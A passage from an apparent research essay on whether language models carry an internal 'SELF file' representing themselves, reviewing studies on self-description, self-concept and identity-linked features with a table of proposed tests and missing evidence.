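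*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that, over nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly fitted AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the descriptions more flattering but no more accurate about the particular model. So when a model says it can't open images, the information may come from a general file on assistants rather than a SELF file. An experimenter looking for a SELF file should therefore use facts that are false of most other models.

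Another question is what a model's "I" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains each model on one of five answers, including the weights, the running instance and the whole family of related models, to test whether changing the answer changes behaviour. The same method could show whether a model still associates facts about the weights with "I" after it is trained to take "I" to mean the running instance.

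### How far this goes towards a SELF file

A search of arXiv found no study designed to look for a SELF file. The book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies the theory of mental files to AI, but it calls the framework deeply metaphorical and uses it to discuss what names refer to when an AI system uses them. The table compares the most closely related experiments with the tests for a SELF file.

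| Test | Nearest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | In stories, models combine separate statements about a character (Prakash and colleagues) | Pairs of facts about the model itself |
| Joint change | One edit changes several responses that depend on who wrote a message (Li and colleagues) | Facts about the model, and a comparison with another individual |
| Persistence | In one model, the mark keeps its strength along a message of about 50 to 65 tokens (Li and colleagues) | Long conversations, and facts learned after the researchers have found the item |
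| Separation and linking | Models act on descriptions of a named chatbot (*Taken out of context*) | A check that the model keeps the facts apart from itself until it learns the name is its own |
| Action | The mark affects which role a model takes in a game (Li and colleagues) | Action on stored facts, as when a model stops its own process |
| Container structure | None found | Deleting the item and looking for the facts by another route |

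No study has yet combined the two most promising lines of work. Li and colleagues can edit something that matters specifically to the model, but they did not teach it any facts about itself. The experiments with named chatbots teach such facts but test only behaviour, so they do not show whether a single internal item produces it.
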